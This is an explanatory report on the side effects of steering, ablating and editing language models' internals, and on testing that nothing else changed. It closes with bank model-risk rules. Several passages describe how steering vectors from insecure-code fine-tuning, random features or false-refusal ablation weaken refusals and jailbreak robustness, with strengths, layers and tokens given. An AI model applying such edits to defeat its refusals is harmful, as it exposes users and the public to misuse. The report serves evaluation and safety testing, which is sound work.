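They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Next, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. They then added three times this difference to the activations in four of the original model's 64 layers while the model processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens of its reply. They repeated the experiment on five other models, with slightly different layers. The table gives the percentage of the 313 harmful requests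 in the StrongREJECT misuse benchmark that received a coherent harmful answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 |

In all six models, the vector did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from. The harmful answers it produced also contained less unwanted code. On Qwen3.5-27B, they scored 11 out of 100 for unwanted code, compared with 40 for the fine-tuned model's answers, so they were probably easier to use.

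Steering looks more dangerous in this comparison partly because it added the difference at three times its size. Adding it once would come closer to what fine-tuning did to those layers. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, steering at a strength of one in different layers produced a harmful answer to only one of the 313 requests.

The benchmark is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It consists of harmful requests, so a high score means that the model has stopped refusing them. The original work on emergent misalignment mainly studied bad behaviour in reply to ordinary open-ended questions, and Cao and colleagues note that a model misaligned in this way may still refuse direct requests for harm. Their result is closer to the safety audit's than to a demonstration that steering changes a model's character.

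An insecure-code vector comes from a training run, so it isn't an internal edit, and no developer would choose to steer with one. But a developer who got a vector from someone else, or built one from data with unnoticed flaws, could not tell it apart from an insecure-code vector by looking at the file.

Steering caused no such harm when the researchers in the same study repeated the procedure with secure code, at the same strength and in the same layers. Across 613 harmful requests from two benchmarks, the steered model gave no harmful answers, and all but one of its replies were coherent, so the result was not due to the model breaking down. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests on one benchmark and 15.0% on the other. In this case, the vector did not carry over a side effect of the training it came from.

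*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* offers a possible reason why some narrow changes affect other behavior. In two small models, features linked to villains and gaslighting became more active after fine-tuning on harmful data such as bad medical advice. If a model represents giving bad advice partly as playing a bad character, a vector for bad advice may also bring out that character, whereas secure code has no such character attached to it.

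### Removing the safety cost from a vector

Five months after the audit, two of its researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), showed in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that most of the damage is avoidable. They still removed one direction from the vector, but they searched for that direction instead of assuming that it should be the known refusal direction.

The search compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful requests, some of them inside attack templates. It looks for the direction whose removal from the steering vector best restores the probability of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot". On prompts about the trait, steering with the cleaned vector must produce nearly the same output as steering with the original. On harmless prompts, it must not make refusal words more likely than they are in the unsteered model.

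The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of attack).

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

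The search used only three of the six attacks, but the gains carried over to the other three. The cleaned vectors kept most or all of the intended effect, from an average of 88% on Qwen 14B to 113% on Llama. Steering towards these traits therefore doesn't have to harm refusals.

False refusals rose slightly. At one of the strengths tested, Llama refused XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests up to 4.2 percentage points more often with a cleaned vector than with the original. The two limits on the search kept this increase small. When Li and Kasneci removed both in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points. Attacks also succeeded slightly less often, so a developer who looked only at attack rates would have preferred that version.

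A cleaned vector is still a new edit that needs testing. On Qwen 7B, it reduced harmful compliance well below the unsteered model's level, which is an improvement but still a change from the baseline. The search also protects only the behaviours it measures, so one that measures only refusals and the intended trait would not prevent a shift in political views. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that covers several kinds of safety behaviour, steering against hallucination shifted one model's political views 21% to the right and another's 19% to the left. Steering that weakened refusals often harmed judgements of everyday morality as well, by up to 26%, and social behaviours degraded by up to 76%.

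### Steering with a labelled feature

Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of thousands or millions of features, may provide cleaner steering vectors. They represent each set of activations as a sum of a few of these features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. A developer can then pick a feature by its label and add its vector to the activations, without writing contrasting questions.

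Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of steering's side effects on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 for 29 features related to social bias and politics. For all 29, scores on MMLU and a test of medical knowledge stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable.

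Steering a feature by factors between −5 and 5 still changed other behaviours. As the factor for a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" rose across this range, the model's gender-bias score rose by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the texts in which it is active, which may not match the effect of turning it up.

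Some of the broad effects were useful. A feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores on all nine dimensions tested, including a 17% fall for age, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. But the study covered only 29 features out of millions and used five evaluations, so it could have missed other off-target effects.

Later work on open models looked at refusals, which the Anthropic study had not tested. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with each of 1,000 features, at a strength that lowered its MMLU score by less than one percentage point. They found that 668 of the features made the model comply with at least five of 100 harmful requests it had refused. A feature for modal verbs, such as "can" and "must", made it comply with 35. Averaged over all features and requests, harmful compliance was 4.6%, the same as for random vectors. The feature and random-vector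 experiments used different layers, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but having labels for the features clearly didn't make steering safe.

A feature that defeated refusals in one category of harm often left refusals in other categories intact. When steered with random vectors, Llama complied with 13% of requests in the fraud and deception category but only 0.1% of those for sexual content. A re-test with a handful of harmful requests could easily miss a vector's failures in other categories.

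Steering a feature can reduce ability too. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it harder to misuse but worse at factual recall and reasoning. Steering a feature about philosophy caused similar losses, so they seem to come from the method rather than from trying to make the model safer. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measured which features a steering vector disturbs, then built vectors that raise a chosen feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. Their vectors gave a better balance between effect and coherent text, but this method can only avoid disturbing features that the autoencoder has found.

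An overall score can hide which answers steering suppresses. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering models away from stereotypes before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped answers, as intended, but afterward it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. The combined metric did not show this difference.

### Removing a direction

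Anthropic tested adding features but not zeroing them out. The most direct evidence on ablation comes from Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026). They tried to reduce over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play.

One of their five methods removes a false-refusal direction from the model's activations. It computes this direction from the difference between harmless questions that sound alarming and ordinary ones, and a true-refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Before removing the false-refusal direction, it subtracts the part that overlaps with the true-refusal direction, which is meant to leave genuine refusals alone.

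The ablation appeared to succeed on ordinary tests. Llama 8B answered 43% of the harmless questions in one over-refusal benchmark before the ablation and all of them afterward. The table shows the other results before and after. The safety score comes from a classifier, and 100 is the safest.

| Model | MMLU (%) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
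| Llama 8B | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 7B | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3B | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2B | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

A developer who checked only general knowledge and plain harmful requests would probably have approved all four edits, but safety under jailbreaks fell in every model and nearly halved in Llama 8B. The four methods that add a vector had the same weakness, even though Goyal and Daumé included examples of correct refusals when building the vectors. A targeted re-test therefore has to include attacks such as jailbreaks for any edit that affects refusals.

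### Strength, layer and tokens

The damage from steering does not grow evenly with strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model and checked the results on 11 real ones. They measured overall performance by cross-entropy, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. For a small strength α, steering raises it by about

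½ κ α²

where κ is never negative and depends on the vector and the model. There is no term proportional to α because training has already brought the cross-entropy to a minimum, so a small step either way makes it slightly worse. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the loss of performance.

This rule breaks down at high strengths. Models rescale their activations before using them, so once αv is much larger than the original activations h, the rescaled sum is almost the same whatever h was. The output then stops depending on the prompt, and the loss levels off because there is no more information from the prompt to remove.

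Refusals need not follow the same curve, because the rate of harmful compliance isn't necessarily lowest when α is zero. In Li and Kasneci's tests on Qwen 14B, steering at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 raised the success rate of one attack by 17.5, 33.4 and 45.5 percentage points, roughly in proportion to the strength. For another attack, the increases were 1.4, 7.1 and 14.2 points. Where the increase is proportional, halving the strength halves it but cuts the general performance loss to a quarter. This may be why safety can deteriorate at strengths that barely change MMLU scores.

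The harm can also rise and then fall. Cao and colleagues varied the strength of the insecure-code vector on Qwen3.5-27B, using the model's first 16 layers.

| Strength | Coherent harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.6 |
| 2.5 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 |

The zero at the end is based on just four replies out of 313 that were coherent enough to count, so it doesn't mean the model had become safe again. A developer who tested only strengths of 1 and 5 would have seen almost no harmful answers at either and missed the peak between them.

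Reversing the sign of a steering vector doesn't always reverse its side effects. On the Qwen models in Li and Kasneci's tests, attacks generally succeeded more often with positive steering and less often with negative steering. But on Llama 3.1 8B, one attack's success rate rose by 29.9 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. A developer who builds a vector for sycophancy and then subtracts it therefore needs test results for the negative setting.

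The effects of steering also depend on which layers are steered. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors did the most damage in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and much less in the late ones. Developers often steer in the middle layers. When Cao and colleagues compared layers in Qwen3.5-27B, steering layers 22 to 25 produced 33.6% harmful answers, and steering layers 21 to 24 produced 14.4%. Part of that gap may be variation between runs, because their main experiment steered layers 22 to 25 at the same strength and produced 23.3%.

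There is less evidence on which tokens to steer. Anthropic steered both the user's question and the model's answer, and suggested that steering only the answer might give cleaner results. Korznikov and colleagues did not steer the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat, which made the text more coherent. Steering only a few tokens doesn't necessarily limit the effect to those tokens. In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues stopped steering after the first three tokens of the reply, and the model still wrote full harmful answers. Refusals usually show in the first few words, so steering those words can change the rest of the reply.

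A test result for a steered model therefore applies only to one combination of vector, strength, layers and tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then choosing a lower value that keeps the loss of performance within a set limit. This is a sensible way to protect general quality, but it would not detect weaker refusals. A developer who wants to adjust the strength after release would have to run the safety tests at closely spaced settings across the whole permitted range. In Cao and colleagues' sweep, raising the strength from 2 to 2.5 quadrupled the rate of harmful answers.

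## Can a developer predict side effects and show that nothing else changed?

Developers can predict some of an edit's side effects, but the available methods miss many of the largest ones. No test can show that nothing else changed, only that one behaviour, on one kind of prompt, has not got worse by more than a stated amount. For rare failures, even that takes thousands of prompts.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

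Ong and colleagues first measured the side effects they wanted to forecast. They listed 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions and spotting harmful intent, and tried to build a steering vector for each in three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four replies each time. Another model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

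For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to the scores against steering strength. The slopes make up the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. A typical vector significantly changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths tested. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors that made the model elaborate also made it give more examples and volunteer more suggestions, while vectors for terse answers had the opposite effect.

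The side effects between two traits often depend on which one is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects when they differ.

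Ong and colleagues' forecast avoids this problem by representing the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. It needs only ordinary, unsteered replies, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. From these the researchers fit a matrix W that predicts the activations a few layers later from those at the steered layer. They also fit a probe r for each behaviour, a list of weights that estimates the behaviour's score from the later activations. The predicted effect of steering with vector v is

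rᵀWv

Suppose the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 0) for thoroughness and both (0, 1) for admitting uncertainty, and W has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness becomes (1, 0.5) at the later layer, where the probe for admitting uncertainty gives a score of +0.5. Steering towards admitting uncertainty becomes (−0.5, 1), and the thoroughness probe gives −0.5. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, which would suggest that steering towards one behaviour doesn't affect the other.

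The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of a held-out vector. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, from the largest decrease to the largest increase.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect of other vectors | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
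| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but falls far short of the limit. These figures exclude the 21 to 30 behaviours per model for which the researchers could not fit a reliable probe. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's correlations drop to between 0.22 and 0.30.

### Direction and size

A tester needs to know which way a behaviour will move and how far. The forecast predicted the direction correctly for 68–78% of the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50–58%. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66–75%, and the difference between it and the forecast was within the margin of error. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

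The forecast predicted the size of effects less well than a much simpler method, which is to pick the five behaviours that other vectors moved most. Of those picks, 42–54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25–34% of the forecast's top five. Across all pairs, the tenth that the forecast flagged included only 18–23% of the tenth with the largest measured effects, and flagging half of all pairs would have caught 62–69% of them. The simpler method works because some behaviours react to almost any steering. The measured behaviour accounted for 34–49% of the variation in the size of effects, and the steered behaviour for only 5–15%.

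So a developer who steers the same model often should probably measure a cross-effect matrix once, then re-test the most sensitive behaviours after every edit. The developer can also use the matrix to predict the likely direction of a change, for example that refusals will become less common. Building the matrix took about 128,000 replies per model and, by the researchers' estimates, roughly 180 to 210 hours on a single GPU. A frontier model would need much more computing, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each new model because the behaviours with the most side effects differed between models.

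Such a list could still miss safety problems. The forecast's rank correlations on four core safety behaviours were only about 0.18 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 on Qwen, and they are very noisy because there were only four behaviours to rank. The prompts included borderline requests but no jailbreaks. One of the researchers also rated replies without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four of 15 behaviours.

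Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation, in any of the three models, between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on refusals. This weakens the case for checking that overlap, which closely tracked harmful compliance in the safety audit of steering. Both results may be right, because the audit used harmful requests and attacks, while this study compared about 50 vectors on ordinary and borderline prompts. Either way, low overlap isn't a good reason to skip the refusal tests.

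### Testing knowledge at increasing distances

When an edit changes what a model knows, the tester has to choose questions rather than behaviours. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) chooses them by their distance from the edited topic. It studies unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most unlearning methods involve further training and so are not internal edits, but the same test would work for a knowledge edit or an ablation.

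They started from the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and reduced these to 584 seed topics. For each topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted facts from each article and wrote five questions about them, which gave 352,961 different questions. For influenza B virus, for example, the closest articles cover other flu viruses. Rhinovirus ranks between 50th and 100th, herd immunity ranks between 250th and 500th, and later articles are mostly unrelated.

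The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance:

R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

Rinberg and colleagues measured how eight unlearning methods affected Llama 3 8B's accuracy at different distances from the removed topics. Accuracy fell most near those topics, and the loss shrank with distance. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM, but TAR and GradDiff left a substantial loss at every distance. Earlier work had tested the same eight methods on MMLU and reported only minimal losses, so a general exam can miss damage that a test arranged by distance can detect.

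The shape of the curve seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly the same curve on four model families with 7 to 34 billion parameters. If this holds for other methods, a developer could measure a method's curve once and use it to decide how far from the target to test. The evidence that it does is thin, because the researchers list only one other method, RMU, among their extra runs, and only on one additional model.

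A tester following this approach would ask about the edited topic, then about neighbouring topics, and include some questions on distant topics as a check. The neighbouring questions also test whether the edit worked. Models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the same or closely related topics, so much of the supposedly removed knowledge remained.

The benchmark covers one subject area and uses only multiple-choice questions, so it would miss a change in refusals or writing quality. It could also distort comparisons, because the correct answer is B or C for about 82% of the questions. A model so badly damaged by an edit that it always answered C would score 44%, while one that always answered A would score 10%, though neither model's answers would depend on the questions. This could happen even when two models are compared on the same questions,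 where Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't matter. Shuffling the answer options would fix the problem.

### Facts that a model stores close together

How close two facts are in meaning may not reflect how a model stores them. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how close they are inside the model. Its method, CLaRE, takes each fact's activations at the last token of its subject, in the deepest of the layers thought to store facts, which is about a third of the way through the model. It defines the entanglement of two facts as the cosine similarity of these activations, computed before any edit.

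They tested the method on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B). They edited one fact in each pair with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods, then measured how much the model's output changed for the other fact. The correlation between entanglement and the size of this change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an older method based on gradients. The output changed little when entanglement was below about 0.7, but the changes grew sharply above that level.

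These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do in practice. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which makes a correlation look stronger than it would on randomly chosen facts. For Llama 3, one table in the paper gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with one measure of change, while another gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what appears to be the same comparison.

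CLaRE's advantage is that it finds links a person would be unlikely to guess. In a collection of 11,427 facts, the most entangled one in GPT-J was Kate Winslet's citizenship, which had an entanglement above 0.7 with 1,257 others. One cluster in the same model contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. After an edit to one fact in such a cluster, a tester would re-test the others. These links can be consistent with the finding that damage shrinks with distance in meaning, because the average loss among distant topics can be low even when a few losses are large.

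Some facts hardly change when a highly entangled fact is edited. When Baser and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make London the capital of Denmark, the model's recall of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden barely changed, although the two facts had an entanglement score of 0.88. They therefore treat a high score as a warning of risk. But they also list a change of 2.12 in an answer's log-probability as "minimal". If the logarithms are natural, the answer became about eight times more or less likely, which a tester would want to know about.

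CLaRE can only flag facts that someone has added to the collection, and it does not predict effects on refusals or reasoning. Its scores also describe the unedited model, so the developer would have to recompute them after a long series of edits, when damage has accumulated and activations have shifted.

All of these methods work better for adding tests to a list than for removing them. A tester can check what the list misses by running a random sample of the tests left off it. If several of those tests show a change, the selection was poor and the developer should run the rest.

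### Finding no change and showing no change

After choosing the tests, a developer has to show that nothing important got worse, and a small test can easily miss a real change. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 of 500 test requests before an edit and 2 of 500 afterwards, a rate of 0.4% both times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, so the true rate could have tripled.

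In a non-inferiority test, the developer sets a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they will treat as unimportant. The edited model passes only if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for its difference from the original model is within the margin. If that end falls outside the margin, the test has not shown that the edit is safe, even if the measured difference is zero. An equivalence test limits the change in both directions, which suits behaviours such as refusal, where too much and too little are both problems.

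Developers seldom report results this way. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one stored with less precise weights, performed as well as the original. None of the claims was based on a numerical margin set beforehand. The answers to individual questions on the relevant tests were also unpublished, so outsiders could not check the claims.

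How much a passed equivalence test shows depends largely on its margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared models' scores in the two languages with a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points between languages, but their scores still counted as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but for harmful answers that occur 0.5% of the time, even a margin of 2 points would allow the rate to rise fivefold.

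### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Giving both versions the same prompts makes a test much more sensitive. Suppose the baseline gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the edited model gets 782. If the tester treats these scores as two separate samples, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 16% of the time. Now suppose the tester compares the answers question by question and finds that 30 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If the edit had made no difference to accuracy, each of these 42 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and 30 or more would have gone from right to wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

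This is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which both versions agree. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied it to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Storing some of Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate results at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points across about 25,000 questions. According to the test, chance alone would produce such a drop about 2 times in 100,000.

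For a non-inferiority test on the same prompts, the number of prompts needed is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² d / m²

where d is the share of prompts on which one version is right and the other wrong, and m is the margin. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is no worse at all. Singh found that d was typically 0.14 when a compressed model took MMLU. With a margin of 2 points, that requires 2,164 questions, and halving the margin would quadruple the number.

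Singh presents this formula as suitable for an equivalence test, but an equivalence test has to rule out a change in each direction. With 2,164 questions, such a test would pass an unchanged model only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 3,000 questions.

The same comparison can reveal changes that don't appear in the total score. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those, the compressed model and its original got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right.

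Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kübler and colleagues argue that the share of changed answers is a poor measure of damage, because some answers change even without an edit. When they reran the same model with the same settings, 1.3% of the scored answers changed because of rounding, and 2.7% changed when they used different hardware. They also found two compressed models in which about 9% of answers had changed, but only one had become less accurate.

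They are right about overall accuracy, but in a safety test it can matter which answers changed. If an edited model stops helping with five requests about lock-picking and starts helping with five about explosives, its score stays the same but the model is more dangerous. A tester should read the individual changes, after first running the baseline twice to see how many answers change without the edit.

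### How many prompts a rare failure takes

If an edited model fails none of 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. A model with failure rate p passes every trial with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, and this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The 95% upper limit is therefore 0.1%. For any test with no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that receives ten million such requests a month would fail 10,000 times. The secure-code steering vector produced no harmful answers to 613 requests, but by the same rule its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.5%.

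This limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 requests aren't 3,000 independent trials, because a model that refuses one wording will usually refuse the others. The limit also doesn't show whether the edited model fails more often than the baseline, which might have failed once in 100,000 trials.

Comparing two low rates takes more prompts. Suppose the baseline fails 0.5% of the time and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With separate prompts for each version, the number needed per version is

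n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

That would produce about 23 failures before the edit and 47 after it. Public safety tests are much smaller. On StrongREJECT's 313 requests, the expected number of failures would rise from about 1.6 to 3.1.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, depending on how much their failures overlap. A paired test needs only about 1,600 prompts if the edited model fails wherever the baseline did and also on another 0.5% of prompts, but still about 4,700 if the two versions fail on unrelated prompts. The developer won't know how much the failures overlap until some results are in.

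Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which the baseline model's result never changes. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of a harder version of MMLU. It was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Dropping these nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions still included 86–89% of the answers that changed in two compressed models. This is sensible for measuring general ability. But a safety test should keep the requests that the baseline always refuses, because a new failure matters most on those.

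### Running many tests at once

If a developer tests each of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours at the 5% level after an edit that changed none of them, an average of 67 × 0.05 ≈ 3.4 tests will wrongly show a change. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁷, or about 97%. A developer who gets an average of three false alarms per edit may start to ignore alarms.

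The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 67 tests needs a p-value below about 0.075%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/67, the next smallest with 0.05/66, and so on until one fails. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot replies, combines Holm's method with McNemar's test. Ong and colleagues used a looser correction, meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the effects flagged.

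Bonferroni's correction reduces false alarms, but it also makes the tests miss more real changes unless the developer uses more prompts. With the correction for 67 tests, detecting the rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 10,600 prompts per version instead of 4,700.

Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If the edited model must pass all 67, the developer doesn't need a correction to guard against approving a bad edit, since one behaviour that is worse by more than the margin should be enough to block it. But if an unchanged model passes each test 80% of the time, its chance of passing all 67 is less than one in a million. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer needs about three times as many prompts in each test. These figures again assume that the tests are independent, and the problem would be less severe if the behaviours were related.

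Kübler and colleagues also offer three ways to combine results into one decision: pooling all the answers, looking only at the benchmark with the most significant drop, and combining the p-values of the separate tests. Pooling works best when damage is spread evenly. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled test did not detect a significant drop (p = 0.21), but the test based on the most significant drop did (p = 0.014). An internal edit could easily damage just one or two behaviours, so a pooled score alone is not enough. Flagging a model when any of the three tests reaches the 5% level can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

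### Output distance as a cheap screen

Before running full evaluations, a developer can compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the next token. This needs no judge and no correct answers, so it can cover far more prompts than a safety test. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the baseline gives token i the probability Pᵢ and the edited model gives it Qᵢ, the divergence is

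KL = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is zero when the two versions give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

The average divergence over many prompts can be misleading. One edit might only shift a choice between two synonyms from 50–50 to 57–43 on every prompt, for an average divergence of about 0.01. A second edit might change nothing on 999 of every 1,000 prompts but reduce the chance of refusing a dangerous request from 99% to 1% on the remaining one. The divergence on that prompt is about 4.5, so the average is about 0.0045. By this measure, the second edit looks less than half as disruptive as the first.

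A small average KL divergence limits how much any behaviour can have changed, but only loosely. If the divergence is measured over whole replies, Pinsker's inequality limits any rise in the share of harmful replies to √(KL/2). An average of 0.0045 therefore allows a rise of up to 4.7 percentage points. To guarantee a rise of no more than 0.1 points, the average would have to be below 0.000002. Few useful edits are likely to change a model that little, and rounding differences alone might exceed that limit.

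Baser and colleagues used two other distance measures, which have their own limitations. One is the change in the log-probability of the original answer, which doesn't show what the model would say instead. The other is the straight-line distance between the two versions' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, adding 1 to every logit produces a distance of about 316 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

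The screen is more useful for finding prompts to examine than for approving an edit. A developer can run both versions on a large and varied set of prompts, sort the prompts by divergence and read the replies to those at the top. The one dangerous request in the example would stand out there, at 4.5. The comparison should cover at least the first several words of the reply, because two versions can begin the same way and then differ. Some of the largest divergences will come from the change the developer wanted, and the screen doesn't distinguish these from harmful ones. It also can't detect a change on a kind of prompt that isn't in the set.

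## How do banks decide whether a changed model needs new approval?

In the European Union, a bank needs its supervisor's approval to change a credit-risk model if the change is on a list of major changes, or if it lowers the bank's calculated risk by at least a set percentage. For other changes, the bank only has to notify the supervisor. US regulators set no percentages and let each bank decide how thoroughly to check a changed model. Neither approach applies directly to language models, but the European rules deal with several problems that internal edits also raise, such as a large change made in small steps.

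### Why banks have rules for model changes

Banks must hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. To calculate how much it needs, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier loans, and adds up the results. EU law requires capital of at least 8% of this total, called risk-weighted exposures. For example, a €1 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as €500,000 and requires at least €40,000 of capital.

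Regulators publish standard risk weights, but a bank can get permission to base the weights on its own models, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. A rating system is the set of models, methods and data that a bank uses for one type of loan, such as mortgages.

A bank needs less capital when its models rate its loans as safer, so it has a reason to prefer changes that lower the risk estimates. A change made in good faith can also lower them by mistake. But models need regular maintenance as new data arrive, and an outdated model is also a risk. The rules are therefore meant to separate changes that a supervisor should examine from those that a bank can safely make on its own.

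### The US guidance

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2, applies to many kinds of statistical models, not only those that determine capital. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued it in April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and on what the bank uses it for. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Models that help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it is becoming material. Materiality describes how important a model is, not how much a change alters it.

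The guidance has no separate test for changes. When, how and how often a bank validates a model can depend on how often the model changes and how extensive the changes are. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the bank urgently needs to use it sooner, the regulators advise telling the people who rely on the model about its limitations and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. An AI developer who rushes out an internal edit to stop a harmful behaviour could take the same precautions while the tests are running.

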